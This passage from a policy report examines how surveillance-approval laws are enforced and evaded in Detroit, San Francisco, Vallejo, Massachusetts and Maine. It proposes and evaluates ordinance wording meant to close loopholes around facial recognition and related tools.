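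Under the majority's test, sensors across the whole city would have been harder to challenge than a limited program, because living in a monitored area would not have set any resident apart from the others. Residents might still have asked for a declaration that the city had broken the law, a request that has its own test in Michigan.

#### A breach without a clear remedy

The court was not sure that the residents were entitled to anything. It wrote that officials could not treat procedural safeguards as "mere technicalities", but it also found that nothing in the parts of the contracts it had seen conflicted with the ordinance, and that the police had held meaningful public discussions before the votes. It sent the question back to the trial court, along with the city's arguments that the residents had sued too late and that a ruling would no longer make any practical difference.

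The city's top lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the decision did not void the use of ShotSpotter. According to BridgeDetroit (2025), John Philo, a lawyer for the residents, saw a double standard, because a contractor can lose its contract over a breach of ordinary purchasing rules. The residents had cited Michigan cases from 1946 and 1958 in which courts strictly enforced competitive bidding rules. Those rules protect the public's money and rival bidders, and a court could reasonably treat the public's right to information as equally important. But Detroit's council could have settled the matter by making a contract void if the report was late.

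The trial court does not appear to have ordered a remedy before the expansion contract expired on 30 June 2026. That day the council voted 5–4 to keep ShotSpotter for another nine months.

### San Francisco's borrowed cameras

The Union Square Business Improvement District, a private body in San Francisco's main shopping area, runs a network of more than 400 cameras. It gave police access during the Pride celebration in June 2019, a few weeks before the city's surveillance ordinance took effect, and again for the Super Bowl in February 2020. During the protests over George Floyd's murder in May and June 2020, police had a live link to the network. An officer checked it several times for crowds in the square and found "no activity", according to the trial court's summary.

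Three activists, Hope Williams, Nathan Sheard and Nestor Reyes, sued that October because the Board of Supervisors had not approved this use. San Francisco's ordinance, unlike Detroit's, lets "any person affected" sue, and the city accepted that the activists qualified.

The case depended on a grandfather clause that let a department "possessing or using" a technology before the ordinance took effect continue until the board passed an ordinance on its policy. The activists argued that the police had used the cameras too little to qualify. In February 2022 the trial judge ruled that the access during Pride was enough. Under that reading, a department that borrowed access to a large camera network for one weekend could keep the right to use it for years.

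The activists appealed, but in September 2022 the supervisors approved a policy for police use of private cameras, with some changes and a 15-month limit. In June 2023 the California Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023), dismissed the appeal as moot because a decision could no longer give the activists effective relief. The court did not decide whether the police had broken the law in 2020, and it ordered the activists to pay the city's appeal costs.

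The court stressed that the activists had asked only for an order and a declaration, the kinds of relief the ordinance offered. A claim for damages generally survives a change in the law because it concerns harm that has already happened. Oakland's rule on damages could therefore allow a similar case to continue after the council approved the tool.

### Vallejo's phone tracker

A cell-site simulator, often called a stingray, imitates a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to it and police can locate them. A 2015 California law requires a city council to approve, at a regular public meeting, both the purchase of such a device and its "usage and privacy policy".

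Vallejo's council approved the purchase on 24 March 2020, as the city was shutting down for the pandemic, and left the police chief to write the policy. The campaign group Oakland Privacy had warned the city that this would break the law. The group and two residents sued, but the city bought the device at the end of August, according to the Vallejo Sun.

The city argued that the law required the council only to authorise the creation of a policy. Judge E. Bradley Nelson rejected this argument in the Solano County Superior Court's *Order Granting Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2020). He noted that the legislature had written "the" policy, which meant a particular text that councillors and the public could read before the vote. He also found from the bill's amendments that lawmakers had shortened this requirement without removing it.

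Nelson prohibited the city from operating any such device "unless and until" the council had voted in public on an actual policy. He did not order the police to return the one they had bought.

The case had already changed the policy by then. After Nelson's tentative ruling in September, the city brought the policy before the council for public hearings in October and November. EFF reports that the revised version banned surveillance of activities protected by the First Amendment and banned sharing data with federal immigration authorities. It also required better public logs and gave the council oversight of upgrades.

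Of the three lawsuits, only Vallejo's led to an order to stop using a tool. The plaintiffs there sued within about two months of the council's vote, the law specified the exact step the council had skipped, and the city had no earlier use of the tool to defend. Detroit's residents waited more than five months after the first committee meeting to sue, and the city argued that this delay should defeat their claim.

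### Why defendants rarely find out

Criminal defendants have the strongest reason to challenge an unapproved tool, since excluding evidence might keep them out of prison. But breaking a city's approval rule does not normally make evidence inadmissible. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an arrest based on probable cause did not violate the Constitution even though state law did not allow it, so prosecutors could use the drugs police found. To get evidence excluded because police broke a surveillance ordinance, a defendant generally needs a law that provides for exclusion, as Somerville's ordinance does.

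An ordinance may not bind the prosecutor. The ACLU's model ordinance bars city bodies from offering unlawfully obtained data as evidence in court, but county or state prosecutors handle most serious cases. The model partly deals with this by requiring the city to destroy the data and forbidding it to give the data to anyone voluntarily. The city must give the defence a copy of any data that might help a defendant before destroying it.

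The bigger obstacle is that the defendant has to know the tool was used. Suppose an officer gets a name from an unapproved face search and shows a witness the person's photograph. If the witness picks it out, the prosecutor can call the witness at trial and never mention the search. US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence, but they can argue that this duty doesn't cover a lead they don't intend to use at trial. Most convictions also come from guilty pleas, often entered before a defence lawyer has examined how the police found the suspect.

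Secrecy agreements make it harder to stop an agency that skips approval. The FBI required Baltimore's police to sign one when they obtained stingray equipment, and a detective later cited a federal agreement when refusing to answer questions about the devices in court, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2021), which drew on Baltimore Sun reporting.

Courts can order disclosure once a defendant knows what to ask for. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of robbery, was entitled to information about a facial recognition search, including the software's error rates. New York City police had run the search for New Jersey detectives. Such information is useful to the defence, but Arteaga already knew about the search when he asked for it.

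This leaves enforcement mostly to campaign groups and residents, who can challenge only the uses they find out about. Detroit's contracts and Vallejo's purchase appeared on public agendas, and EFF exposed San Francisco's camera link through a records request. But if one officer phones another and asks them to run a search, there may be no record for these groups or residents to find.

### When a federal agency breaks a spending rule

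Spending money on a system that a funding rider prohibits violates the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officials to spend or commit more than Congress has made available. An official who does this can be dismissed or suspended without pay. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The agency head must report the violation to the president and Congress.

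The act's weakness is that the agency is usually the first to decide whether it has broken the law, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The department appears never to have prosecuted anyone under the act.

GAO can investigate, publish a legal opinion and tell Congress about a violation that an agency has not reported. It can't punish officials or order an agency to stop, and the executive branch does not consider itself bound by GAO's opinions. Congress can give GAO more influence by making a program's funding conditional on a GAO report, as it did for Secure Flight.

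In 2011, a spending rider barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China unless a later law specifically authorised it. The office took part in talks with Chinese officials that May. The Justice Department considered the rider unconstitutional where it interfered with the president's power over diplomacy, but GAO concluded in October that the office had violated the rider and the Antideficiency Act by spending about $3,500.

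The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone, but Congress cut the office's budget by about a third for the following year. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote the rider, chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that budget. Congress can cut an agency's budget without going to court, but the cut also affects work unrelated to the breach.

Courts seldom hear these disputes because a plaintiff in federal court must have been personally harmed, and being a taxpayer is rarely enough. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress could not sue over a general loss of legislative power. The Antideficiency Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

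People have the best chance of stopping an agency when it is spending the forbidden money against them. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court let defendants in marijuana cases rely on a spending rider that protected state medical marijuana laws, and ruled that the Justice Department could not spend money prosecuting people who had fully complied with those laws.

A traveller might have used the same reasoning to challenge the risk scores that Congress had tried to ban from passenger screening. But the government kept the scores secret, so the traveller would have had trouble proving that a score had caused a missed flight or a search.

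### Approval after the fact

Lawmakers who learn that an agency skipped a step often approve the tool afterwards. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens across the country. The best-documented disputes had mixed results:

| Dispute | Was there a breach? | What lawmakers did next |
|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, phone tracker | Yes, a court found | Held hearings on a stricter policy for its use |
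| San Francisco, private cameras | No, according to the trial court; the appeal left it open | Approved the use with changes |
| Detroit, gunshot sensors | Yes, a court found | Extended the contract |
| Oakland, emergency drone use | Yes, in the view of privacy commissioners | Approved drones with limits |
| New Orleans, live face alerts | Disputed | Considered legalising them, then withdrew the proposal |
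| Mountain View, shared plate records | Yes, the city's police found | Ended the contract |
| TSA, commercial data in tests | Yes, of the Privacy Act | Congress banned spending on such data |

Lawmakers moved towards allowing the tool in four of these seven disputes and imposed a ban or ended a contract in two. The list over-represents cases that led to a lawsuit or a public argument, so it can't give a reliable rate. It still shows that finding a tool's use illegal seldom settles whether a city will keep it.

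The case for approving a tool after an agency has skipped approval is that a pre-approval rule gives the decision to elected lawmakers, and they have now made it. If they think the tool is useful, banning it to punish the police would also hurt residents. Before Detroit's 2026 vote, residents commented for weeks in committee and for about two more hours at the final meeting, so they had the debate that the late report had undermined in 2022. Lakesha Brooks told the council that her seven-year-old son would have died after a shooting if the sensors had not alerted police.

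The council could also examine results from earlier use, which are not available when a council votes before first use. Police responded to 24,225 alerts in 2024 and 2025, according to company figures in Dailey (2026), *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*. They recovered shell casings in just over 12% of cases and gave aid to a victim in fewer than 1%. BridgeDetroit reported that Police Chief Todd Bettison told the council that alerts had led to 256 arrests in the previous year and might have saved 114 shooting victims. His figure for victims is compatible with the company's, since 1% of the alerts is about 240 cases. Councillors could reasonably disagree about whether these results were worth $2.1 million for nine months.

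Opponents reply that approving a tool afterwards rewards the department for skipping the vote, because the department gets to use the tool in the meantime and a tool already in use is harder to refuse. In a statement published by EFF, Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of Northern California accused San Francisco's police of breaking the law to spy on protesters and then "trying to change the law". The supervisors' vote also ended the activists' appeal, so no higher court ruled on what the grandfather clause covered.

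The objection is strongest when the agency loses nothing by breaking the rule. Vallejo had to defend a lawsuit, accept stricter limits and leave its device unused until the council had voted properly. Detroit's police kept their sensors running throughout the case, and when the council eventually voted, it let them keep everything they had gained from the earlier contracts.

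## Which wording closed which loophole?

Since July 2021, police in Massachusetts have had to send their face searches through one of three offices, and the state has published details of 65 requests from roughly the first three years. A similar law in Maine helped three residents get a town to take down cameras with built-in face search. Both laws are much longer than a simple ban on unapproved use, and much of the added text addresses ways around such a ban.

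### One sentence and seven requests

Suppose a city ordinance consists of one sentence: "No department shall deploy facial recognition without council approval." Over the next year, the police chief receives seven requests.

| Request | Does the sentence stop it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| A detective wants to try a company's face search on an open case, using a free account | Arguable | The case is real, but the department can call the search a test |
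| A neighbouring force offers to run a search | No | The neighbour deploys the software |
| A private camera network offers live face alerts | No | The network deploys the software |
| An investigator wants to follow a suspect through video by his clothes | No | The software doesn't examine faces |
| A supplier adds a search for people to plate readers that the council has approved | No | The search doesn't use faces, and the cameras have approval |
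| An officer on a federal task force wants to use a federal face search | Probably not | A federal agency runs the system |
| The department wants to bring back a face search program that the council refused, under a new name | Yes | The sentence covers facial recognition whatever the program is called |

The sentence clearly stops only the renamed program. The council can deal with most of the others by changing the wording one piece at a time.

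### Name every step

The first change replaces "deploy" with "seek funds for, acquire, borrow, test, access or use". The free trial now needs a vote, because the detective accesses the software whether or not anyone calls it a test.

Maine's 2021 law *Facial surveillance* says that, with some exceptions, public bodies may not "obtain, retain, possess, access, request or use" a facial surveillance system. The word "possess" became important in Houlton, a small northern Maine town that had bought cameras with built-in face search. Three residents objected to the town keeping the cameras at all, and in November 2025 the town agreed to remove them.

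Michael Kebede of the ACLU of Maine read the law less strictly. He said that a town could have such cameras if it sent every face search through the state, according to The County's *County town turns off its surveillance system* (2025). The text seems to support the residents' stricter reading, because its exceptions let police request a search and keep the results but don't mention owning a system. No court has decided the question.

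### Cover results from someone else

The second change adds "or request or use its results from anyone else". This stops the neighbour's search and the private alerts, even though the department does not run the software itself in either case.

Maine's law covers both facial surveillance systems and "information derived from a search of a facial surveillance system". It also forbids public bodies from making agreements with third parties to obtain either one, and from issuing permits for third parties to use either one. Boston and Brookline have similar rules on agreements and permits, according to the Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology's *Final Report* (2022), a study that the Massachusetts legislature ordered.

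A ban on agreements with other agencies doesn't stop police from informally asking those agencies to run a facial recognition search. Boston officials said in 2021 that police could still use the technology through other agencies. Bans that cover the search results go further because they make such favours a violation, but officers in San Francisco and Austin still asked other forces to run searches.

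Exceptions for outside evidence can also reopen the gap. Maine lets police use "evidence that has been generated from a search" if it relates to a specific crime, but doesn't specify who must have run the search. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220* is stricter, because police can receive such evidence only if no public official knowingly solicited it or helped obtain it in violation of the law. An officer who installs an app to receive alerts has arguably solicited them, but one who gets an unexpected email has not, and it may be hard to prove that the officer expected the email.

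Police have a reasonable objection to rules on outside results. William Brooks, the police chief in Norwood, Massachusetts, and a member of the commission, compared a face match to a call to an anonymous tip line. Detectives check the tip and drop it if nothing else connects the person to the crime. On that view, it makes little sense to refuse a good lead because of how someone produced it. The comparison fits an unsolicited match better than it fits a search an officer requested, since police don't choose whose name a caller gives them.

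#### Bind the officer as well as the department

The officer on the federal task force can still argue that the city's police department isn't using anything. Maine's law prevents this argument by binding each "public employee or public official" performing official duties. The city can do the same by writing "no department or city employee, including one assigned to a task force".

This stops the city's officer from running the search, but a federal colleague can still run it and act on the result. An officer working under federal authority might also dispute the city's power to set the rule. San Diego instead exempted its task force officers.

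A rule that binds only the police has a similar weakness. New York's police rules prohibited comparing suspects' photographs with images from outside the department's collection. A detective still got access to Clearview AI through a fire marshal, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

### Include successors and components

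The city's wording applies to a technology, so an agency can't avoid it by renaming a program. A law that applies to a named program needs a successor clause to close that loophole. The clause in Congress's 2003 ban on Total Information Awareness covered the program's components as well as any successor.

The city could still use the wording about components. Without it, a department might keep a refused program's photo collection and indexing software, leave out the final matching step, and wait for a council more likely to approve the program.

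There is little evidence that successor clauses work. Some of the Total Information Awareness research continued as Basketball, but Congress had put an exception in the same section, so the successor clause was never tested on its own. A successor clause also doesn't stop an agency from changing what a program does while keeping its name, as TSA did with Secure Flight.

### Define the technology by what it does

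The next change replaces "facial recognition" with "technology that identifies, follows or searches for people by their face, body, clothing or movements", so an agency now needs a legislative vote before using the clothing tracker.

Massachusetts' law leaves a loophole because its broad wording is in the definitions and not in the duty to use the three offices. The law defines facial recognition to include the head and body, and it has a second category for "gait, voice or other biometric characteristics". But the duty applies only to a "facial recognition search", which compares an unidentified person's face with still images of people whose identities are known. It doesn't cover police who search hours of video for a suspect's face or follow someone by build or walk.

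The definition of facial recognition also leaves out "the use of search terms to sort images in a database". This exception is sensible for someone looking up old photographs by date, but it could also cover an officer who searches the database by typing in a description of a coat.

In Springfield, Massachusetts, the council restricted facial recognition until the police propose rules and the council approves them. But police have used another tool, the city's licence plate reader system, to search for people as well as cars. Crockford and Pattichis (2026) reported this in *Flock data from Springfield show why we need clear, enforceable state guardrails*, after reviewing logs of searches that drew on the readers between January 2024 and early October 2026.

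The ACLU model bill would cover both tools. It applies to any electronic device or software that can collect or analyse information associated with a particular person or group, and its examples include "surveillance target tracking" software. San Diego enacted a definition nearly as broad, and its council later voted on dozens of police technologies. No council is known to have used such a definition to refuse a clothing tracker.

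### Require a new vote for new features

The broader definition covers the supplier's new search for people, but the police can argue that the council approved the plate readers and whatever they contain. The council can counter this by specifying that approval covers only the functions and data sharing described in the policy it approved.

The ACLU's model bill requires a vote before a department uses an existing tool "for a purpose or in a manner not previously approved". San Diego's ordinance has a similar rule, with an exception for some updates.

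Houlton's council tried a narrower rule in June 2025, which prohibited officials from enabling facial recognition on the town's cameras unless Maine law authorised it (The County's *Houlton will turn its controversial surveillance cameras back on*). The town manager promised that the feature would be "disabled and never enabled". The town took the cameras down about eight months later, so there was little time to see whether the rule worked. It also relied on employees with access to the system not to turn the feature back on.

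Outsiders' access to a city's data can change even when the city has no new purpose for it. According to Springfield's logs, federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, searched its license plate data directly. Police across the country gave immigration, or an agency that enforces immigration law, as the reason for nearly 1,500 searches of that data.

York, Maine, switched off its Flock license plate readers in late 2025 while officials investigated how the data was being used. The town manager, Peter Joseph, said they found that Flock had shared data with federal immigration agencies on a trial basis without public disclosure. York restricted access to local use. An outside auditor now monitors access, and officials report on use at public meetings twice a month.

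York's experience suggests that a vote on new features needs to be paired with regular checks, because officials can't ask for approval of a setting they haven't noticed.

### Ban secret agreements with suppliers

A supplier or federal agency may require a police department to keep a tool secret, which makes it hard to describe the tool to a council. Sebastopol's *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* has a section titled "Prevention of secret surveillance technology contracts and agreements". The ACLU model, like San Diego's ordinance, voids agreements that conflict with it. But the model voids those signed before the law took effect only "to the extent permitted by law", since a city may not be able to cancel an agreement it has already signed.

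This change makes it easier for the council to learn about the seven requests, but doesn't stop any of them by itself. The one clear consequence so far has been less oversight, since San Diego's council exempted task force officers because of the police department's agreements with the FBI.

The ACLU model also prohibits contracts in which a city pays for privately owned surveillance data or sells its own. That would stop a department from buying a broker's files, but it wouldn't stop a private network from sending alerts for free, as Project NOLA did without a contract.

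### Make approvals expire

The last change ends every approval after two years unless the council renews it. Its main effect is that police have to stop using a tool if the council does nothing, whereas under San Francisco's Proposition E they can keep using a new tool if the supervisors never vote on it.

An expiry date ended the legal permission for France's experiment with video-analysis software, even though Parliament had voted for an extension. San Diego's council had to vote again on tools that police were already using, and in November 2026 it rejected the policy for streetlight cameras.

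With all these changes, the city's sentence becomes a short law:

> Without council approval, no department or city employee, including one assigned to a task force, may seek funds for, acquire, borrow, test, access or use technology that identifies, follows or searches for people by their face, body, clothing or movements, or request or use its results from anyone else. This rule applies to any successor or component of a refused program. Approval covers only the functions and data sharing described in the approved policy, and ends after two years. Any agreement that conflicts with this rule is void.

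As written, this stops all seven requests unless the council approves them. But it can't bind the neighbouring force, the private network or the federal agency, which may run searches and act on them without the city's involvement.

### Massachusetts: three offices for every search

A state can bind nearly every police force within its borders, so it can prohibit an officer from asking a neighbouring force to run a face search and also prohibit that force from running it.

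The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles has used face recognition since about 2006 to catch people applying for licences under false names. It soon told police they could also send in photographs of unknown people. Records the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained through a lawsuit show that the registry ran hundreds of scans a year for police. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the Drug Enforcement Administration and New York City's police asked for scans between 2016 and 2018. No state law governed the searches, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Clearview cameras and Karen* (2021).

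The new law took effect on 1 July 2021. A police search normally goes through these steps:

1. An officer gets an order from a judge. The officer must give specific facts that provide reasonable grounds to believe the search would help an ongoing criminal investigation or reduce a substantial risk of harm.
2. The officer's agency sends a written request to the registry, the State Police or the FBI.
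3. State Police staff log and evaluate the requests they receive, then search the registry's collection, which held nearly six million images when the commission studied it.
4. Each quarter, police agencies send the state's public safety office a record of every search. It includes who asked, why, which database they used and how many matches came back.
5. The office publishes the records and yearly totals.

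Police don't need an order to identify a dead person, or in an emergency with a substantial risk of harm. They must still make a written request, and in an emergency they must document the facts that justify it.

The Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) and the 2023 and 2024 editions list the requests that the State Police received:

| Period | Requests | With a court order | Without one | Searches with a potential match |
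|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to September 2022 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2022 to October 2023 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 45 | 37 | 8 | 14 |

Two requests from September 2023 appear in both of the later reports, so the total is 65. The law doesn't limit searches to serious crimes. Many requests concerned fraud or theft, and police obtained orders in vandalism and shoplifting cases as well as in rape and homicide cases.

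#### Did the law change what police did?

According to the records, police used the official route and usually got a court order first, which they did not need before the law. This is good evidence that practice changed, at least for the recorded searches.

It is harder to say whether the number of searches fell. The reported count dropped from hundreds a year to eight, but the older figure may include checks for licence fraud, which the new reports leave out. The public safety office's first report, *Facial Recognition Searches*, says that the State Police could not determine how many of their 2020 searches would have met the new definition. The registry also runs its own fraud checks, which are separate and far more numerous. It told the commission that it compared nearly 6,000 images a day with its collection.

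The reports may also miss searches that police ran elsewhere. In a survey the commission sent in August 2021, nine agencies said they were using facial recognition and eleven said they had used or tested it before. The systems they named in a follow-up included Clearview AI and Rhode Island's fusion centre. About 200 local departments didn't answer the first survey. A search that a detective ran through a private account would appear in the state's reports only if the department reported it.

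There is also some evidence that police broke the rules while using the official route. In June 2023 a Norwood detective obtained an emergency search without a court order. The stated reason was identity fraud and larceny by cheque, and it is hard to see what substantial risk of harm that involved, but the report doesn't call the search a breach or give more facts.

The paperwork is also inconsistent. The 2024 table marks eight searches as having no written request. Seven were to identify dead people, and these needed written requests even though they didn't need orders. Police may have skipped this step, or the office may have filled in the column wrongly. The eighth concerned a fraudulent licence, and the law exempts some State Police work on identity documents. The office's 2023 report describes all 14 requests as written, but its table marks three of them as not written.

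In one of the 2024 requests, an officer listed under "JTTF", the usual abbreviation for a Joint Terrorism Task Force, wanted to identify a dead person. This shows that a task force officer can use the state's route, but it doesn't show how often task forces search federal systems instead.

The Massachusetts Legislature's bill *House No. 4640* would put a single State Police group in charge of receiving requests and running searches. It would also require a public hearing before the state approved any new face recognition software.

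### Maine: a stricter test and a public log

Maine's law bans public bodies from using facial recognition but allows police to request a search to identify a dead person, to identify a missing or endangered person, or to investigate a serious crime. For a criminal investigation, police need probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the image committed the crime. This is a higher standard than the one Massachusetts judges apply, although Maine doesn't require a judge's order.

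For a search within Maine, police must ask the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles. For a search by the FBI or another state's licensing agency, they must go through Maine's State Police. They can contact those agencies directly only when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and must then report the request to the State Police as soon as practicable. The State Police have acknowledged asking out-of-state agencies for facial recognition help with criminal investigations, according to the State of Maine's *Commissioner's Response to Maine Sunday Telegram Story*.

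The bureau and the State Police must log every request. The logs are public records once identifying details of the person under investigation are removed. They list the requesting official and department, the date, the databases, the suspected offence, and the race and sex of the person under investigation. There seems to be no published statewide count, so there is less evidence of how often police use this route in Maine than in Massachusetts.

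#### Houlton's missing requests

Houlton bought its cameras in 2022 with $130,000 in federal pandemic relief money. In January 2024 the police chief, Tim DeLuca, told the town council that 50 cameras would soon go up to protect municipal buildings. He didn't mention that the system could match faces. He acknowledged this in court in February 2025, after a resident, Craig Harriman, sued for information.

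The Bangor Daily News then obtained the cameras' access logs for 2024. The County's *Documents reveal how Houlton has used its controversial surveillance system* (2025) reports that the logs recorded 5,266 searches of "profiles", which the system creates for people it has detected. Houlton made no requests to the state that year.

If the profile searches used facial recognition, the town had very probably broken the law thousands of times. Mark Lipscombe, who owns a local computer business, said they did. The logs don't confirm this, and town officials haven't said whether anyone used the feature. But reporters could compare the town's logs with the state's records, which they couldn't have done if each police department had kept its own approvals.

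Lipscombe, Harriman and a third resident, Patrick Bruce, prepared to sue. The County's *Houlton has 60 days to remove its facial-recognition surveillance system* describes the settlement they reached instead. The town had to remove the cameras, delete the data within 90 days and pay an outside auditor to verify the deletion. Employees lost access to the system within days.

The cameras came down in February 2026, but at the time the town had not confirmed that it had deleted the data or hired the auditor (The County, *Houlton’s surveillance cameras are gone, but where is the data?*, 2026). Harriman sued again in September over records he said the town was withholding, and the town asked the court to dismiss the case (Tomaselli, *Houlton asks court to dismiss public records case over surveillance cameras*, 2026).

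Maine's law therefore didn't prevent the purchase or the first year of use, but it gave residents a strong enough claim to end both without a trial.

### Which designs have evidence behind them?

In the table, "supported" means practice changed after lawmakers adopted the wording, and the wording plausibly helped. "Plausible" means the wording fits the loophole, but the evidence is mixed or indirect. "Untested" means no known case shows the wording stopping anything.

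| Design | What it stops on paper | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every step | Free trials, loans and early purchases | Houlton gave up cameras it was not allowed to "possess" | Supported, mainly by one settlement |
| Third-party clause | Neighbours' searches and private alerts | Officers in San Francisco and Austin asked for searches anyway | Plausible |
| Binding individual employees | Searches by officers on task forces | San Diego exempted these officers | Untested |
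| Successor clause | Renamed programs and their components | Congress made an exception for some of the work | Untested |
| Definition by function | Tracking by clothing or build | San Diego voted on many tools, but no known clothing tracker | Plausible |
| New vote for new features | Additions to approved tools | York found unapproved sharing through a check of its data, not a vote | Untested |
| Ban on secret agreements | Contracts that hide a tool from the council | San Diego's ban led to an exemption | Untested |
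| Expiry of approvals | Use that continues by default | France's permission lapsed, and San Diego's repeat vote ended a program | Supported |
| A few named offices | Searches without a request on record | Massachusetts police sought court orders, and Maine's records exposed a gap | Supported for the searches on record |

The third-party clause does not qualify as "supported" because the evidence comes from places where it failed. It may have discouraged other officers from asking, but decisions not to ask leave no record.

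### What tighter drafting costs

Broad wording covers equipment that nobody wanted to regulate. Many phones unlock by recognising their owner's face, so a ban on possessing facial recognition could outlaw an ordinary work phone. From the start, Maine's legislature exempted phones, software that blurs faces, and iris scanners in jails. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months to let departments keep such devices.

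The redrafted city clause would need exemptions like these. It would also cover an officer who uses ordinary video software to search security footage for a man in a red coat. The council might want to vote on that if the software follows the man across hundreds of cameras, but not if it speeds up one recording from a shop.

Central offices may slow police down when time matters. Massachusetts' emergency requests included ones about suicidal threats, an unresponsive jogger and a missing juvenile who might have been a victim of sex trafficking. The state publishes the time of each request but not the time of the answer, so nobody can tell from its reports whether going through a central office caused a harmful delay.

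Enforcement costs money too. Houlton's town manager blamed the residents' lawsuits and records requests for using up the town's annual legal budget. The residents could reply that the town would have spent less if it had answered their questions sooner.

Strict rules also give agencies a reason to ask for exemptions, and a council under pressure may grant more than the problem requires. San Diego's review process was too slow for emergency dispatch systems, but the council exempted police databases and analysis software as well as those systems. A narrower law with a quick procedure for routine equipment might have lasted better. Maine's list of exemptions has that advantage because it names particular devices and uses and leaves the rule intact for everything else.
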